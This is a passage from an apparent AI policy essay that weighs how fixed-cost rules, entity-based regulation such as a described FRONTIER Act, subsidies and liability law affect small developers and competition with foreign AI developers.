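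Rules with a fixed cost also favour large companies. A startup with $50 million couldn't pay a $200 million premium, and established developers might welcome a rule that kept it out. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to put up money or insurance against environmental damage. About 6% left the business almost immediately, most of them small. Those that left tended to have worse environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. So a barrier to entry can be useful if it keeps out companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause.

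Lawmakers can also spare small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the largest developers instead of particular models or uses. They say that rules about uses can discourage ordinary businesses from adopting AI, and that technical definitions of a dangerous model soon go out of date.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, took a similar approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, explains that it would require yearly audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only about five companies would face continuous outside assessment. Smaller developers that trained very large models would only have to file reports. This protects newcomers, but it does less for safety where safety depends on the weakest developer,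 which may well be small.

The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer. Jensen and colleagues note that a country may regulate too little in order to outcompete its rivals, and a tax on American computing could move the work abroad. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei opposed a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must be stopped from building AI first. But the essay also proposed compulsory risk assessments and government power to block unsafe models, so he evidently thinks developers can meet some legal requirements without falling behind those states.

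Some of these arrangements hold up better than others against foreign competition. A subsidy gives developers no reason to leave, and foreign companies can use the published research too. Liability can reach a foreign company that has customers or property in the country. Under the AI LEAD Act, an American firm could find it harder to get dropped from a lawsuit if it used a model from a developer beyond the reach of US courts, so it might prefer a developer that victims can sue. None of this would restrain an attacker who lives outside the reach of American courts, downloads a foreign model's weights and buys nothing.
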